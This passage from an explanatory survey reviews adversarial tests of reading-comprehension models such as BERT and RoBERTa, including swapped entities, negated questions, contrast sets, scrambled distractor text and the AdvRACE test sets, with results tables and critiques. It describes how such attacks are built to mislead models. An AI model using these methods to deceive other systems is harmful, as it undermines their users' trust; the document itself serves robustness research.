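One valid example replaced "the United States" with "Tuvalu" in a question about withdrawal from the Bretton Woods Accord. A senseless one was "What scorer did the case go before the supreme court?", where "scorer" replaced "year". A model that still returns the year has ignored a word that matters, but it isn't clear what it should have returned instead.

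If we count only valid attacks, entity swaps succeed on about 46% of questions (0.84 × 54.7%) and word swaps on about 48% (0.51 × 95%). The large gap between their raw success rates therefore comes mostly from invalid questions. Both estimates are on the low side because the search stops at its first success, and when that question is invalid, a valid one might have turned up later.

"What" questions were harder to attack than others, making up 42.1% of the successes and 56.4% of the failures. This may be because "what" indicates less about the type of answer than "who" or "where", so the model has to use more of the question. Before the attack, the model also gave its answers a lower average probability on the questions that the search could attack (72.9%) than on the others (83.8%).

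RoBERTa did better than BERT, and the largest entity search succeeded against it 34.5% of the time. BERT failed on 90.7% of the questions on which RoBERTa failed, but the same altered questions that worked against RoBERTa worked against BERT only 17.5% of the time.

### Training the model to notice

An obvious remedy is to show the model altered questions during training and teach it to abstain on them. Welbl and colleagues added a second term to the training loss,

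L = L(original questions) + λ × L(altered questions),

with λ = 0.25 for SQuAD 2.0. In one version the program altered entities at random. In the other it searched for alterations that fooled the model at that point in training. The table shows the results for the larger BERT on SQuAD 2.0, with 256 replacements per round in the attack.

| Training | Attack success | F1, answerable | F1, unanswerable | F1, all |
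|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 54.7% | 77.1% | 76.0% | 76.5% |
| With random alterations | 18.9% | 72.2% | 80.7% | 76.5% |
| With searched alterations | 28.3% | 76.4% | 77.1% | 76.7% |

Random alterations gave the better defence. Overall F1 didn't change, which Welbl and colleagues describe as robustness without a loss in standard performance. But the model lost 4.9 points on answerable questions and gained 4.7 on unanswerable ones because it abstained more readily. That makes it harder to attack in this way, whether or not it reads the question more closely. On NewsQA, however, the same training cut attack success from 37.3% to 20.8% with no loss on answerable questions, so abstaining more readily can't be the whole explanation.

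When the attacks used names the model had not been trained on, they succeeded on 20.7% of questions, compared with 51.7% for the ordinary model, so the model had not just memorised the replacement names.

A further experiment used training passages with only one possible answer of the right type, such as a single date for a "when" question. A model can answer such a question without reading the rest of it. The test passages had several candidates. After this training, the smaller BERT scored 48.0% F1 on numerical questions, and 58.9% when the researchers added altered questions to the training data. For dates the score rose from 58.2% to 65.6%, and for people from 63.1% to 66.6%. Without the mismatch between training and test passages, the scores were between 78% and 82%, so the altered questions recovered only a quarter to a third of the loss.

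The training also helped a little against distractor sentences, even though it had not included any. The larger BERT's F1 rose from 66.0% to 70.3% on Jia and Liang's AddSent items, and from 74.9% to 76.5% on AddOneSent. This fits their view that models accept a distractor because they miss how it differs from the question.

Gautam, Zhang and Klakow (2023), in *A Lightweight Method to Generate Unanswerable Questions in English*, later took the replacement entity from the same passage, which makes the altered question look more relevant. Training on these questions raised the larger BERT's F1 on ordinary SQuAD 2.0 from 81.2% to 83.6%, but the larger RoBERTa didn't improve (88.8% before, 88.6% after). They estimate that about 20% of their questions still had an answer. For example, one passage gives a video game's North American release date and adds that Japan got it "the following month".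 If "North America" in the question is changed to "Japan", any reader could still answer it, though not by marking a span. Training on such questions teaches a model to abstain when it shouldn't.

### Negated questions

Sen and Saffari made a simpler change, negating every test question by turning "is" into "isn't" and "did" into "didn't", or by putting "never" before the main verb. For example, "Who was the Norse leader" became "Who wasn't the Norse leader". They kept the original answers as the reference, so a low score is good here.

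The table gives F1 for the smaller BERT after fine-tuning on each of five datasets. The last two columns show what share of the training questions with "n't" or "never" were unanswerable.

| Dataset | Original, all questions | Original, answerable only | Negated, against old answers | "n't" unanswerable | "never" unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 75.6% | 78.5% | 2.0% | 85% | 89% |
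| TriviaQA | 58.7% | 46.8% | 42.0% | 31% | 48% |
| Natural Questions | 73.5% | 70.6% | 68.9% | 37% | 34% |
| QuAC | 33.3% | 20.3% | 16.1% | 17% | 17% |
| NewsQA | 60.1% | 56.3% | 52.3% | 14% | 6% |

Four of the models mostly ignored the negation. The SQuAD 2.0 model almost never gave the answer to the original question, but this probably reflects its training data rather than an understanding of negation.

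A third of the training questions in SQuAD 2.0 are unanswerable, but among those containing "n't" the share is 85%. A model can therefore lower its training loss a good deal by learning to abstain whenever a question contains "n't" or "never", without identifying what the word negates.

In Sen and Saffari's test, every question contains one of these words. A model that follows the rule abstains every time and scores 0% against the old answers. A model that understands negation also avoids the old answers and scores close to 0%, so the scores can't be used to distinguish the two.

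Negated questions that do have an answer would show whether a model understands the negation or just follows a rule to abstain when it sees one. Suppose a passage says that a hospital outsources its laundry but has never outsourced its pharmacy, and the question is what the hospital has never outsourced. A reader would answer "its pharmacy", while a model following the rule would abstain. In the training set, 15% of questions with "n't" are answerable, but Sen and Saffari don't report how the model does on similar questions. Tran and colleagues' negated sentences also made SQuAD 2.0 models abstain, though the "not" was in the passage rather than the question.

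The bias probably comes from the way people wrote the questions. Rajpurkar and colleagues showed crowdworkers the answerable questions as inspiration, and adding "never" to one of these is a quick way to make it unanswerable. In a sample of 100 unanswerable questions, 9% relied on adding or removing a negation, 20% on an antonym and 21% on swapping an entity, number or date. Negation can be a strong clue even if it is uncommon, as long as it is rare in the answerable questions.

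The 2.0% almost certainly covers only the questions that originally had an answer, since always abstaining would earn about 50% on the whole test set. If the same is true of the other four datasets, the fair starting scores are those in the "answerable only" column. On that comparison, the four models kept 79% to 98% of their scores after negation, rather than the 48% to 94% that Sen and Saffari report, and were even less sensitive to negation than the paper suggests.

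### Which question words matter to the model

Altering words one at a time shows which ones a model ignores. Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018), in *Did the Model Understand the Question?*, instead measured the influence of each word directly, using a method called integrated gradients. Let F be the probability of the model's answer, x the vectors of the question's words and x′ the vectors of an empty question. The influence of the i-th entry is

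IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα.

As α goes from 0 to 1, the input moves from the empty question to the full one, and the integral adds up each entry's effect on the probability along the way. The influences sum to F(x) − F(x′). If an answer has a probability of 0.2 with no question and 0.9 with the full question, the words' influences sum to 0.7.

The clearest results come from a model that answers questions about images. Asked "how symmetrical are the white bricks on either side of the building", it correctly answered "very", but the word "symmetrical" had little influence, and the answer stayed the same when Mudrakarta and colleagues changed the word to "spherical". When they replaced the subject of a question with an unrelated noun, the model kept its answer in 75.6% of the cases it had originally got right. Yet it was oversensitive to filler. Adding "in not a lot of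 words" to the front of each question cut its accuracy from 61.1% to 35.5%.

For reading comprehension, the researchers studied a SQuAD model from just before BERT, using 1,000 of Jia and Liang's distractor items. When the distractor sentence lacked a noun or adjective from the question that strongly influenced the model, the attack failed 63% of the time, compared with 40% for the other items. One question asked where Victoria ranks in Australia by gross state product, and "Australia" strongly influenced the model. A distractor about Adelaide's rank in New Zealand didn't fool the model, but one about Adelaide's rank in Australia did. The researchers had also moved the Australia distractor from the end of the passage to the front, so the change of country may not be the only reason it fooled the model.

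This makes distractor errors more predictable. A distractor can differ from the question in a word that matters to any reader and still cause an error, as long as that word doesn't affect the model's answer. None of the models tested was a pretrained encoder, so the study's percentages don't apply to BERT.

### Negation and word order in CoQA

In *Compositional and Lexical Semantics in RoBERTa, BERT and DistilBERT* (2020), Staliūnaitė and Iacobacci looked for similar gaps in pretrained encoders, including DistilBERT, a smaller model trained to imitate BERT. They left the questions unaltered and sorted them by the knowledge they seem to need. The questions came from CoQA, a dataset of conversations in which each question refers to a passage and often to earlier questions. Lexical knowledge is about single words, such as which words are opposites. Compositional knowledge is about how words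 combine, such as what a "not" applies to or who did what to whom.

| Questions | RoBERTa, F1 | BERT, F1 | DistilBERT, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 81.2% | 76.9% | 66.6% |
| Answer lies in a negated phrase | 72.9% | 68.9% | 56.7% |
| Passage has an antonym of a question word | 82.3% | 74.8% | 71.3% |
| Same order of roles in question and passage | 83.5% | 78.5% | 70.0% |
| Different order of roles | 80.7% | 76.4% | 65.8% |

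The models have particular trouble with negation. In one story, something "looked like a bird's belly" but turned out to be a bottle. When asked what looked like a bird's belly, a model typically errs by answering "a bird's belly", ignoring the "not" in the passage. BERT and RoBERTa both score about 8 points lower on negated phrases than on all questions, so RoBERTa's much larger pretraining set raised its scores without narrowing the gap. RoBERTa's advantage over BERT is largest on antonyms (7.5 points), which supports the researchers' conclusion that it mainly learned more about words. Word order has little effect on any of the three models.

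Another example shows BERT relying on a word's usual associations. In a children's story with food and utensils as characters, the cereal is ahead in a race through a bowl of milk. Asked which character swims well, BERT named a human from the start of the story. When the researchers changed "cereal" to "Mark" in the passage, BERT answered "Mark".

Staliūnaitė and Iacobacci then trained the models on an extra task, marking which words fall under a negation. BERT's score on negated phrases rose from 69.7% to 79.7%, while RoBERTa's went from 73.5% to 73.0%. The researchers take such a gain as evidence that BERT had lacked knowledge of negation, but it could also have had that knowledge and not used it. The gain may be unstable, because a combination of BERT models that included this one scored only 70.8% on the same questions.

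A more basic weakness of these comparisons is that questions about negated phrases may also be harder for other reasons, such as longer passages or vaguer wording. A fairer comparison would use two versions of the same item that differ only in the detail being tested.

### Contrast sets

*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) presents items of this kind for ten datasets. Researchers, mostly the people who had built the datasets, made small edits to test items by hand that usually changed the right answer. They made the edits without running a model, so the items don't target any one model's weaknesses. An original item and its edited versions form a contrast set, and a model's consistency is the share of sets in which it gets every item right.

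BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions, is the purest case because the researchers edited only the questions. According to one passage, Deion Sanders took part in the 1992 World Series. The original question asks whether he ever won a World Series, and the recorded answer is no. The edited question asks whether he ever played in one, and the answer is yes.

The five reading comprehension datasets gave these results:

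| Dataset and what it tests | Model | Original | Edited | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ, yes or no (accuracy) | RoBERTa | 86.1% | 71.1% | 59.0% |
| DROP, counting and arithmetic (F1) | BERT with added layers | 79.9% | 54.2% | 39.0% |
| Quoref, what pronouns refer to (F1) | XLNet | 70.5% | 55.4% | 29.9% |
| ROPES, applying a cause to a new case (exact match) | RoBERTa | 47.7% | 32.5% | 17.6% |
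| MC-TACO, common sense about time (exact match) | RoBERTa | 38.0% | 14.0% | 8.0% |

Consistency also depends on the size of the sets. BoolQ has nearly five edited questions per set, and if RoBERTa's errors were spread at random, it would get only about 17% of the sets entirely right. It gets 59.0%, which means that its errors cluster in certain sets. ROPES has one edited item per set, so its low consistency comes more from the model's low scores than from set size.

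Some edits also make an item harder. In DROP, the researchers added reasoning steps to some questions, reversed the meaning of others (such as by changing "shortest" to "longest"), and changed the order of events. In a sample of 100 edited items, the model scored 67.5% F1 on those with extra steps, 53.2% on the reversals and 47.3% on the reordered events. It did worst on the edits that add the least work for a reader, as we would expect if it often ignored the changed detail. But the scores reflect every kind of error, not just repeats of the old answer, so they don't measure undersensitivity alone.

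People found the edited items only slightly harder. Their scores fell from 95.2% to 88.4% on Quoref and from 76.0% to 73.0% on ROPES, while the models lost about 15 points on each. The people tested were the researchers themselves, who knew the tasks far better than a crowdworker would. They answered at least 100 items per dataset, all edited by others on the team. The other three reading datasets have no human scores.

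Gardner and colleagues point out that contrast sets have only "negative predictive power". A failure shows that the model doesn't handle a distinction, but success on a few edits doesn't show that it would handle every other edit.

Later researchers applied the idea to negation. *CONDAQA* (2022) has 14,182 questions about Wikipedia passages with more than 200 expressions of negation, including prefixes such as "un-" and phrases such as "instead of". Crowdworkers edited the passages and then answered the same question for the original and each edited version. The right answer can change between versions, so a model that abstains whenever it sees "never" would score poorly. *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation* (2025) still uses the dataset as its main test, and counts a question as correct only if the model answers it correctly for every version of the passage.

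## Keyword matching and scrambled text in multiple-choice tests

Jia and Liang's AddAny method used a program to tune gibberish to one model through thousands of queries. In multiple-choice reading, gibberish can mislead BERT without this tuning. For *What does BERT Learn from Multiple-Choice Reading Comprehension Datasets?*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2019) fine-tuned the larger BERT in the usual way, then added randomly scrambled words to the test items. They reasoned that people would ignore these words, so a model that changes its answer must rely heavily on keywords.

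The experiments used RACE-M and RACE-H, the middle-school and high-school parts of RACE, and several smaller tests. MCTest has short fictional stories and four options per question. MCScript and its successor MCScript2.0 have stories about everyday activities and two options per question. DREAM has dialogues from English exams and three options per question.

### Scrambled words in the passage or the options

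The first attack changes only the passage. A program joins the question to all the wrong options, scrambles the words, and adds the result to the end of the passage. In one MCScript story, the narrator wakes up and sees that it is only 7:00. The question is what time they wake up, and the options are "seven o'clock" and "9:00 am". The added text is "time in they 00 the wake What am morning up: 9?"

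The program scrambles the words again if too few of them have moved or if a wrong option is still intact, so that the added text contains no claim that competes with the passage. The added text does contain words from every wrong option and, except by coincidence, none from the correct one, so it increases the passage's word overlap with the wrong options only.

The second kind of attack changes the wrong options. One version replaces each wrong option with a scrambled sentence from the passage. Another adds a passage sentence to each wrong option and scrambles the two together. In a RACE-H question about why Jenny stays at home, the correct option is "she doesn't have a job". Under the first version, one wrong option becomes "'s work . is very He after a tired often day".

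The table gives BERT's accuracy.

| Dataset | Chance | Unaltered | Scrambled words in passage | Wrong options replaced | Wrong options extended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RACE-M | 25% | 75.6% | 41.0% | 48.3% | 58.8% |
| RACE-H | 25% | 64.7% | 34.5% | 43.3% | 50.3% |
| MCTest (larger part) | 25% | 69.3% | 31.6% | 36.7% | 43.4% |
| DREAM | 33.3% | 62.8% | 42.0% | 30.6% | 59.3% |
| MCScript | 50% | 87.7% | 36.2% | 14.5% | 29.9% |
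| MCScript2.0 | 50% | 83.9% | 41.2% | 15.4% | 25.5% |

On RACE-H, scrambling the words in the passage cut BERT's margin above chance from 39.7 points to 9.5. BERT did better when the wrong options kept their original words than when sentences from the passage replaced those options. Si and colleagues infer that the original words help BERT recognise wrong options, so it does more than count matches with the passage.

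They report no human scores on the altered items. People would probably find the items with changed options easy, since only the correct option is readable.

The altered options are also longer than the originals, and length could be a cue. Si and colleagues compared the change in length with the change in accuracy and concluded that the two were unrelated, but the correlations they found were moderate (−0.64 on MCScript and −0.40 on RACE-M). The direction of these correlations is unclear because the paper calls the plotted quantity a "drop" in one place and a "change" in another. Length is a weak cue in the original data, where always choosing the longest option scores 55.0% on MCScript and 29.2% on RACE-H.

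### Scores below chance

BERT scored 36.2% on MCScript when the words in the passage were scrambled, while random guessing would average 50%. The test has 2,797 questions, so a guesser's score would rarely be more than two percentage points from 50%.

Reversing all of BERT's answers would give a score of 63.8%, which is better than guessing between two options. BERT was therefore responding to something in the items that favoured the wrong option. When scrambled sentences replaced the wrong options, BERT chose the scrambled text over the correct answer on 85.5% of the questions.

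For a rough sense of scale, suppose the added words decide the answer on a share p of the questions, always wrongly, and BERT keeps its usual accuracy on the rest. Then

0.877 × (1 − p) = 0.362,

which gives p ≈ 0.59. On this simple model, BERT would still read about four in ten questions as well as before. A score below chance doesn't show that a model has lost all ability to answer, only that a misleading cue often overrides it.

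### One wrong option, word by word

Si and colleagues also built up one scrambled option a word at a time and recorded BERT's probabilities. The story, from MCScript2.0, is about ordering pizza and includes the sentence "Then, I found a number to call." The question is "When did they bring total $38.25?" The correct option is "when pizza delivered", and the wrong option was originally "at the counter". The scrambled option mixes the words of "at the counter" with those of the passage sentence.

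BERT scores each option separately, so the correct option's score stayed the same throughout. The change in the wrong option's score therefore equals the change in its log-odds, ln(P/(1 − P)), where P is its probability.

| Added to the wrong option | Its probability afterwards | Change in its score |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 10.7% | |
| "the . , Then I a" | 20.6% | +0.77 |
| "number" | 54.2% | +1.52 |
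| "counter" | 41.7% | −0.50 |
| "at" | 50.4% | +0.35 |
| "found" | 73.5% | +1.00 |
| "to" | 78.4% | +0.27 |
| "call" | 90.1% | +0.92 |

Three content words from the passage sentence, "number", "found" and "call", account for about four fifths of the total rise of 4.3. "Counter", which comes from the original wrong option, lowers the score. Keyword matching would produce this pattern. Si and colleagues suggest that "number" raises the score because it matches the 38.25 in the question, but "number" also occurs in the passage, and the experiment can't show which match is responsible.

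This is only one example, and not a very good test item. The passage, as printed, never mentions $38.25, and the narrator tells the shop "carry out", which doesn't fit well with a delivery. The effect of each word may also depend on the words before it.

### Does BERT notice the scrambling?

Si and colleagues conclude from these attacks that BERT "is not able to detect the correct word order or the grammar", but their other results don't support a claim that strong.

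In one variant, each wrong option is a scrambled copy of the correct answer. All the options then contain the same words, so a model that ignored word order could only guess. BERT scored 44.1% on RACE-H and 63.6% on the larger part of MCTest, where guessing would score 25%, so it must have used word order. On MCScript it was barely above chance, at 55.6%. A person would do much better, but not perfectly, because scrambling doesn't change a one-word answer.

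Another variant adds an unscrambled passage sentence to each wrong option. If word order made no difference to BERT, unscrambled and scrambled sentences would lower its scores equally. They nearly did on RACE-H, where BERT scored 49.6% with unscrambled sentences and 50.3% with scrambled ones. But unscrambled sentences lowered BERT's scores much more on DREAM (35.2% versus 59.3%) and MCTest (19.1% versus 43.4%), while scrambled sentences lowered them more on MCScript.

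The oddest result was on DREAM, where BERT's accuracy rose from 62.8% to 76.1% when the researchers added the correct answer to each wrong option and scrambled the combined text. BERT rejected the wrong options more often even though they now contained every word of the correct answer.

BERT can therefore detect scrambled text, but ordinary fine-tuning does little to train it to penalize scrambled options. All four options in a RACE training item are grammatical, so checking their grammar never lowers the training loss.

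### Training on scrambled or missing text

Si and colleagues then did the reverse. They scrambled or removed text in the fine-tuning data and tested BERT on ordinary items.

| Fine-tuning data | RACE-H | RACE-M | MCScript | DREAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64.7% | 75.6% | 87.7% | 62.8% |
| Questions scrambled | 62.5% | 72.7% | 86.7% | 50.5% |
| Passages scrambled | 56.6% | 63.2% | 86.5% | 46.8% |
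| Both scrambled | 55.0% | 60.6% | 83.3% | 41.2% |
| No questions | 57.8% | 57.7% | 84.5% | 62.2% |
| No passages | 51.5% | 48.1% | 76.8% | 41.9% |
| Options only | 45.3% | 41.9% | 72.5% | 41.5% |
| Chance | 25% | 25% | 50% | 33.3% |

A model fine-tuned without passages scored 51.5% on RACE-H, but this doesn't show how much of RACE-H a model can solve without the passage. Si and colleagues describe such results as achieved "without even reading the question or the passage", yet they left the test items unmodified, so the passages were there at test time. The passages may have raised the score, or they may have lowered it because the model had never learned to answer with a passage in front of the options.

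Later experiments on RACE give a cleaner figure. Si and colleagues removed the passages and questions from both the training and the test data, and RoBERTa scored 39.8% from the options alone, about 15 points above chance. Some of this may come from accidental patterns in how people write right and wrong options. World knowledge is another source. *Analyzing Multiple-Choice Reading and Listening Comprehension Tests* (Raina, Liusie and Gales, 2023) cites work showing that test-takers can also answer many such questions from what they already know, which is a weakness of the test.

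The paper's best-known conclusion, that BERT doesn't need correct word order to solve these tests, is based on the scores for scrambled passages. But on RACE-H, training with ordinary passages raises accuracy by 13.2 points over training without passages, while training with scrambled passages raises it by only 5.1. The other 8.1 points come from the correct word order.

| Dataset | Gain from scrambled passages | Further gain from correct order |
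|---|---|---|
| RACE-H | 5.1 points | 8.1 points |
| RACE-M | 15.1 points | 12.4 points |
| MCScript | 9.7 points | 1.2 points |
| DREAM | 4.9 points | 16.0 points |

The conclusion fits MCScript well. On RACE-H and DREAM, order in the training passages contributes more than the presence of the words.

Even this may not measure the value of order fairly, because scrambled training text also differs from the ordinary text in the test. This difference could have a large effect. On DREAM, removing the questions from the training data left BERT's accuracy almost unchanged, while scrambling them lowered it by 12 points. A scrambled question contains at least as much information as no question, so either scrambling itself does some harm or the results vary a good deal between training runs.

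A more basic problem is that BERT still saw normal word order in pretraining, on billions of words of ordinary text, and in the test passages. The experiment shows that fine-tuning can be partly effective without ordered passages. To find out whether BERT needs word order at all, researchers have to scramble the pretraining text and test passages too.

### Scrambling at the other stages

Later studies did this, mostly with other tasks. "Ordered" here means ordinary text.

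| Study | Pretraining | Fine-tuning | Test | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues, 2019 | ordered | passages scrambled | ordered | RACE-H falls from 64.7% to 56.6% |
| Sugawara and colleagues | ordered | ordered | passages scrambled | multiple-choice tests lose 21.3% of their score on average |
| Pham and colleagues | ordered | ordered | one sentence scrambled | 76% to 89% of correct predictions survive on five tasks |
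| Sinha and colleagues | sentences scrambled | ordered | ordered | accuracy falls by 3.3 points on average |

The work closest to Si and colleagues' is *Assessing the Benchmarking Capacity of Machine Reading Comprehension Datasets* by Sugawara, Inui and colleagues (2019). They fine-tuned the larger BERT model normally on ten datasets, including RACE and SQuAD, then scrambled all the words of each test passage. For span extraction, they shuffled blocks of words as long as the answer, to keep the answer whole. Scores fell by an average of 55.6% for span extraction and 21.3% for multiple-choice reading.

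The second figure is a share of the original score. For a model that started at 70% on four-option questions, it would mean losing a third of the margin above chance. Some of the remaining score doesn't depend on the passage's content, since BERT still scored more than 40% on RACE with every content word removed from the passage.

Sugawara and colleagues intended to test the datasets rather than BERT. If a model answers a question correctly without word order, they count the question as solvable without it. If the model fails, they draw no conclusion, because another model might succeed. This reasoning is sound for most span questions, but in a four-option test a random guess is right a quarter of the time, so one correct answer is weak evidence that a question is solvable without word order.

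A more direct test of keyword matching replaced every word with its part of speech and an identity number. For example, "appear" might become "verb4" throughout a passage and its question. After training on such text, BERT scored 61.2% F1 on SQuAD 1.1 with no vocabulary to use, only grammar and patterns of repeated words. Multiple-choice scores fell far more, since the options often share few words with the passage. This suggests that a multiple-choice test can require more than keyword matching, even though the models also use keywords there.

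In *Out of Order*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020) scrambled the words of one sentence per item in tasks from GLUE, a collection of language tests. They used only items that the model had originally answered correctly and balanced the labels, so guessing would score 50%. On five tasks, BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT together still answered between 75.7% and 89.4% of the items correctly, depending on the task. On a sixth, which tests whether a sentence is grammatical, accuracy fell to 50.7% because the models classified most scrambled sentences as unacceptable. These encoders can therefore detect scrambling when they are fine-tuned on a task that requires it, even though they often miss it in other tasks.

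One of the five tasks, QNLI, is adapted from SQuAD and involves judging whether a text answers a question. In one item, the text gives the dates between which Phillips managed Apollo. RoBERTa correctly classifies it as answering "How long did Phillips manage the Apollo missions?" It also classifies the text as answering "Apollo the Phillips How missions long did manage?", which may not be a mistake, since a person could work out what the scrambled question meant. But RoBERTa's classification is still the same, with 99% confidence, for "How long did Apollo manage the Phillips missions?" That question is readable and means something else, so this result is better evidence of undersensitivity.

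Pham and colleagues traced part of this behaviour to particular attention heads in RoBERTa. The model has 144 heads, 12 in each layer, and each computes its own set of attention weights. In 15 of them, the highest weights between question and text went to pairs of similar words, such as "manage" and "managed", regardless of their positions. Switching off these 15 heads cut accuracy on the selected QNLI items from 100% to 75.5%, while switching off 15 random heads cut it only to 97.0%. Guessing would score 50%, so the model lost about half of its advantage over chance. This is stronger evidence of keyword matching than a fall in accuracy alone, because the experiment changed the mechanism itself.

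They also trained RoBERTa to spot sentences with two words swapped before fine-tuning it on each task. This made the models much more sensitive to scrambling but hardly more accurate. On SQuAD 2.0, average F1 over five runs rose from 80.6% to 80.8%, and the best run reached 81.1%.

### Pretraining on scrambled sentences

None of this removes what a model learns about word order in pretraining. In *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis* (2021), Sinha, Jia and colleagues therefore pretrained RoBERTa from scratch on books and Wikipedia with the words of every sentence scrambled, then fine-tuned it on ordinary text. Its accuracy, averaged over GLUE tasks and PAWS, was only 3.3 points below that of a normally pretrained model. In PAWS, a model must judge whether two sentences that share most of their words mean the same thing, which ought to require word order. The model pretrained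 on scrambled text scored 89.7% on PAWS, and the normal one scored 94.5%.

Sinha and colleagues conclude that pretraining helps mainly by teaching models which words occur together. The model pretrained on scrambled text failed to learn a good deal of grammar. When another noun stood between a verb and its subject, it chose correctly between the singular and plural forms of the verb 59.0% of the time, compared with 91.2% for the normal model and 50% for guessing.

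Fine-tuning seems to make up for some of this. When the researchers also scrambled the fine-tuning data, accuracy on ordinary test items dropped noticeably on most tasks but hardly changed on QNLI and one other task. So a model can learn what it needs to know about word order during either pretraining or fine-tuning, and some tasks require very little of that knowledge.

The experiment didn't include RACE or SQuAD. In *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022) tested the same models on three other reading comprehension datasets. BoolQ has yes-or-no questions, MultiRC has questions that draw on several sentences, and ReCoRD asks for a name missing from a statement about a news story.

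| Pretraining | BoolQ, accuracy | MultiRC, F1 | MultiRC, exact match | ReCoRD, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered | 77.6% | 67.8% | 21.9% | 73.5% |
| Scrambled sentences | 72.4% | 66.2% | 15.0% | 61.1% |
| Ordered, but no position vectors | 66.0% | 52.8% | 3.8% | 23.8% |

The 12.4-point loss on ReCoRD is far above the GLUE average. Ravishankar and colleagues point out that ReCoRD's creators had filtered out questions that a model could solve from simple cues. They count MultiRC among the tasks that scrambling barely affects. This is true of its F1 score, but the model's exact-match score fell by almost a third.

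The model in the last row received ordinary text but no information about token positions. It did much worse than the model trained on scrambled sentences, which suggests that the scrambled model had learned something useful about position. Ravishankar and colleagues found that Sinha and colleagues had scrambled whole words before the tokenizer split them, so the fragments of a rare word stayed together and in order. The model could probably learn from these fragments what it means for one token to follow another. Short sentences also keep some of their original word pairs by chance. Pretraining on scrambled sentences therefore still taught the model a little about order, mostly between neighbouring tokens.

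### When the words give away their order

A model can ignore word order and still answer correctly if the words allow only one sensible meaning. An example from Si and colleagues casts doubt on their assumption that people could learn nothing from scrambled passages. It is a DREAM dialogue about whether a woman should give up her dancing class, and the scrambled text still contains "definitely", "stick", "worth", "effort" and "progress". Most people asked what the man suggests would probably pick "Continue her dancing class" over consulting the teacher or taking a more interesting class.

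Chen, O'Donnell and Reddy (2024), in *When does word order matter and when doesn't it?*, measured how far the words determine their order. For a sentence s and a scrambled version t, they used

pmi(s; t) = log₂ [q(s | t) / p(s)],

where p(s) is the probability that a language model gives the sentence, and q(s | t) is the probability that a second model, trained to unscramble text, gives it after receiving t. A high value means that the scrambled words are nearly enough to recover the sentence. The unscrambling model restored 94.8% of sentences such as "Sam throws the rock", where only Sam can do the throwing. For sentences such as "Sam beats John" it managed 50.6%, no better than a coin toss between the two names.

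They then scrambled test items that RoBERTa had answered correctly. RoBERTa was more likely to still answer correctly when this value was high. The effect was strong for BoolQ, while the sentiment of film reviews hardly depended on order. The researchers call the overall effect significant, but the estimate is imprecise, and its interval, from −0.09 to 3.67, just includes zero.

*Grammatical cues to subjecthood are redundant in a majority of simple clauses* (2022) reports that people and a language model could work out who did what to whom without word order in about 85% to 90% of sampled sentences. A test made of ordinary sentences will therefore rarely show whether a model uses word order.

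Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald (2022), in *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order*, studied sentences whose meaning depends on word order, such as "The onion chopped the chef". They trained small classifiers to tell from BERT's vectors whether a noun was the subject or the object. In the early layers, the vector for "onion" looked like an object wherever the word stood, as we would expect from its usual role. In the later layers, the classifiers could tell this sentence from "The chef chopped the onion", so BERT had used the order of the words. When the researchers moved words by up to two places, the classifiers' accuracy on these unusual sentences fell to near chance.

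BERT therefore represents word order in cases where the meaning depends on it, which rules out the simplest reading of the scrambling experiments, that BERT treats text as a bag of words. But a fine-tuned model may still not use this information when it picks an option, as the question about Apollo managing Phillips shows.

Later work also suggests that text people can't read may still carry information. *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* (2025) describes strings that look like noise to people but from which large language models can answer questions, even about invented things they could not have known from training. A program searched for these strings, so random scrambling wouldn't usually preserve as much information. *Unnatural Error Correction* reports that GPT-4 scored 96.7% on DREAM with normal text and 87.4% when all the letters within each word were scrambled.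 Its score on the arithmetic questions fell further, from 76.1% to 45.7%. *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?* (2026) reports that models often explain a scrambled fixed expression correctly but fail to put it back in order, which people can often do.

### AdvRACE

Scrambled text can show what a model responds to, but real exams don't use it. In 2020, Si and colleagues released AdvRACE, four altered versions of the 4,934-question RACE test set that keep nearly all the text readable. They made the changes without using the models being tested, so every model gets the same items.

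- **Added sentences.** A program alters the question much as in AddSent, but completes it with one of the wrong options and inserts the statement at a random place in the passage. It does this twice, with different wrong options. If it finds nothing to change, as in 28.9% of questions, it adds "not".
- **Swapped letters.** The program swaps two neighbouring inner letters in longer words of the question, and in passage words that also occur in the question or options. This affects only 7.1% of the words, but they are often the ones that matter most.
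- **Extracted options.** An ALBERT model, trained to mark answers in RACE passages, proposes 20 likely-looking spans from each test passage. Three that share few words with each other and with the correct answer replace the wrong options.
- **Generated options.** A language model writes 50 candidate wrong options from the passage and question, and the program picks three that differ enough from each other.

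In one passage, a boy named Everett tries to persuade a town councillor to fund a skateboard park. The added sentences include "Zimmerman was trying to dissuade Mr. Morrison to build an art centre for children." Building an art centre is one of the original wrong options, but the added sentence is about different people and uses "dissuade" instead of "persuade".

The table gives accuracy. The researchers fine-tuned all four models on ordinary RACE, and professional annotators answered 50 items from each set.

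| Test set | BERT | XLNet | RoBERTa | ALBERT | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.5% | 79.9% | 83.7% | 86.0% | 100% |
| Added sentences | 25.5% | 54.1% | 62.3% | 69.2% | 89.8% |
| Swapped letters | 48.8% | 63.4% | 69.4% | 73.0% | 94.0% |
| Extracted options | 32.9% | 44.0% | 48.8% | 52.0% | 95.9% |
| Generated options | 56.3% | 64.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% | 93.9% |

With added sentences, BERT's score is almost exactly chance, but it was probably not guessing. By the same rough calculation as for MCScript, BERT would get this score if the added sentences misled it on 63% of the questions and it answered the rest as usual. The other three encoders lost much less, between 17 and 26 points, so the drop is partly due to a weakness specific to BERT.

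Extracted options sharply lowered the scores of all four models. ALBERT's score fell by 34 points, which removed more than half of its margin above chance. The correct options in RACE usually reword the passage, while the extracted options copy it exactly, so a model that relies on matching text will tend to choose the extracted ones. Using ALBERT to find the spans does not seem to have put it at a special disadvantage, since it lost the smallest share of its score.

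### Are the new wrong options really wrong?

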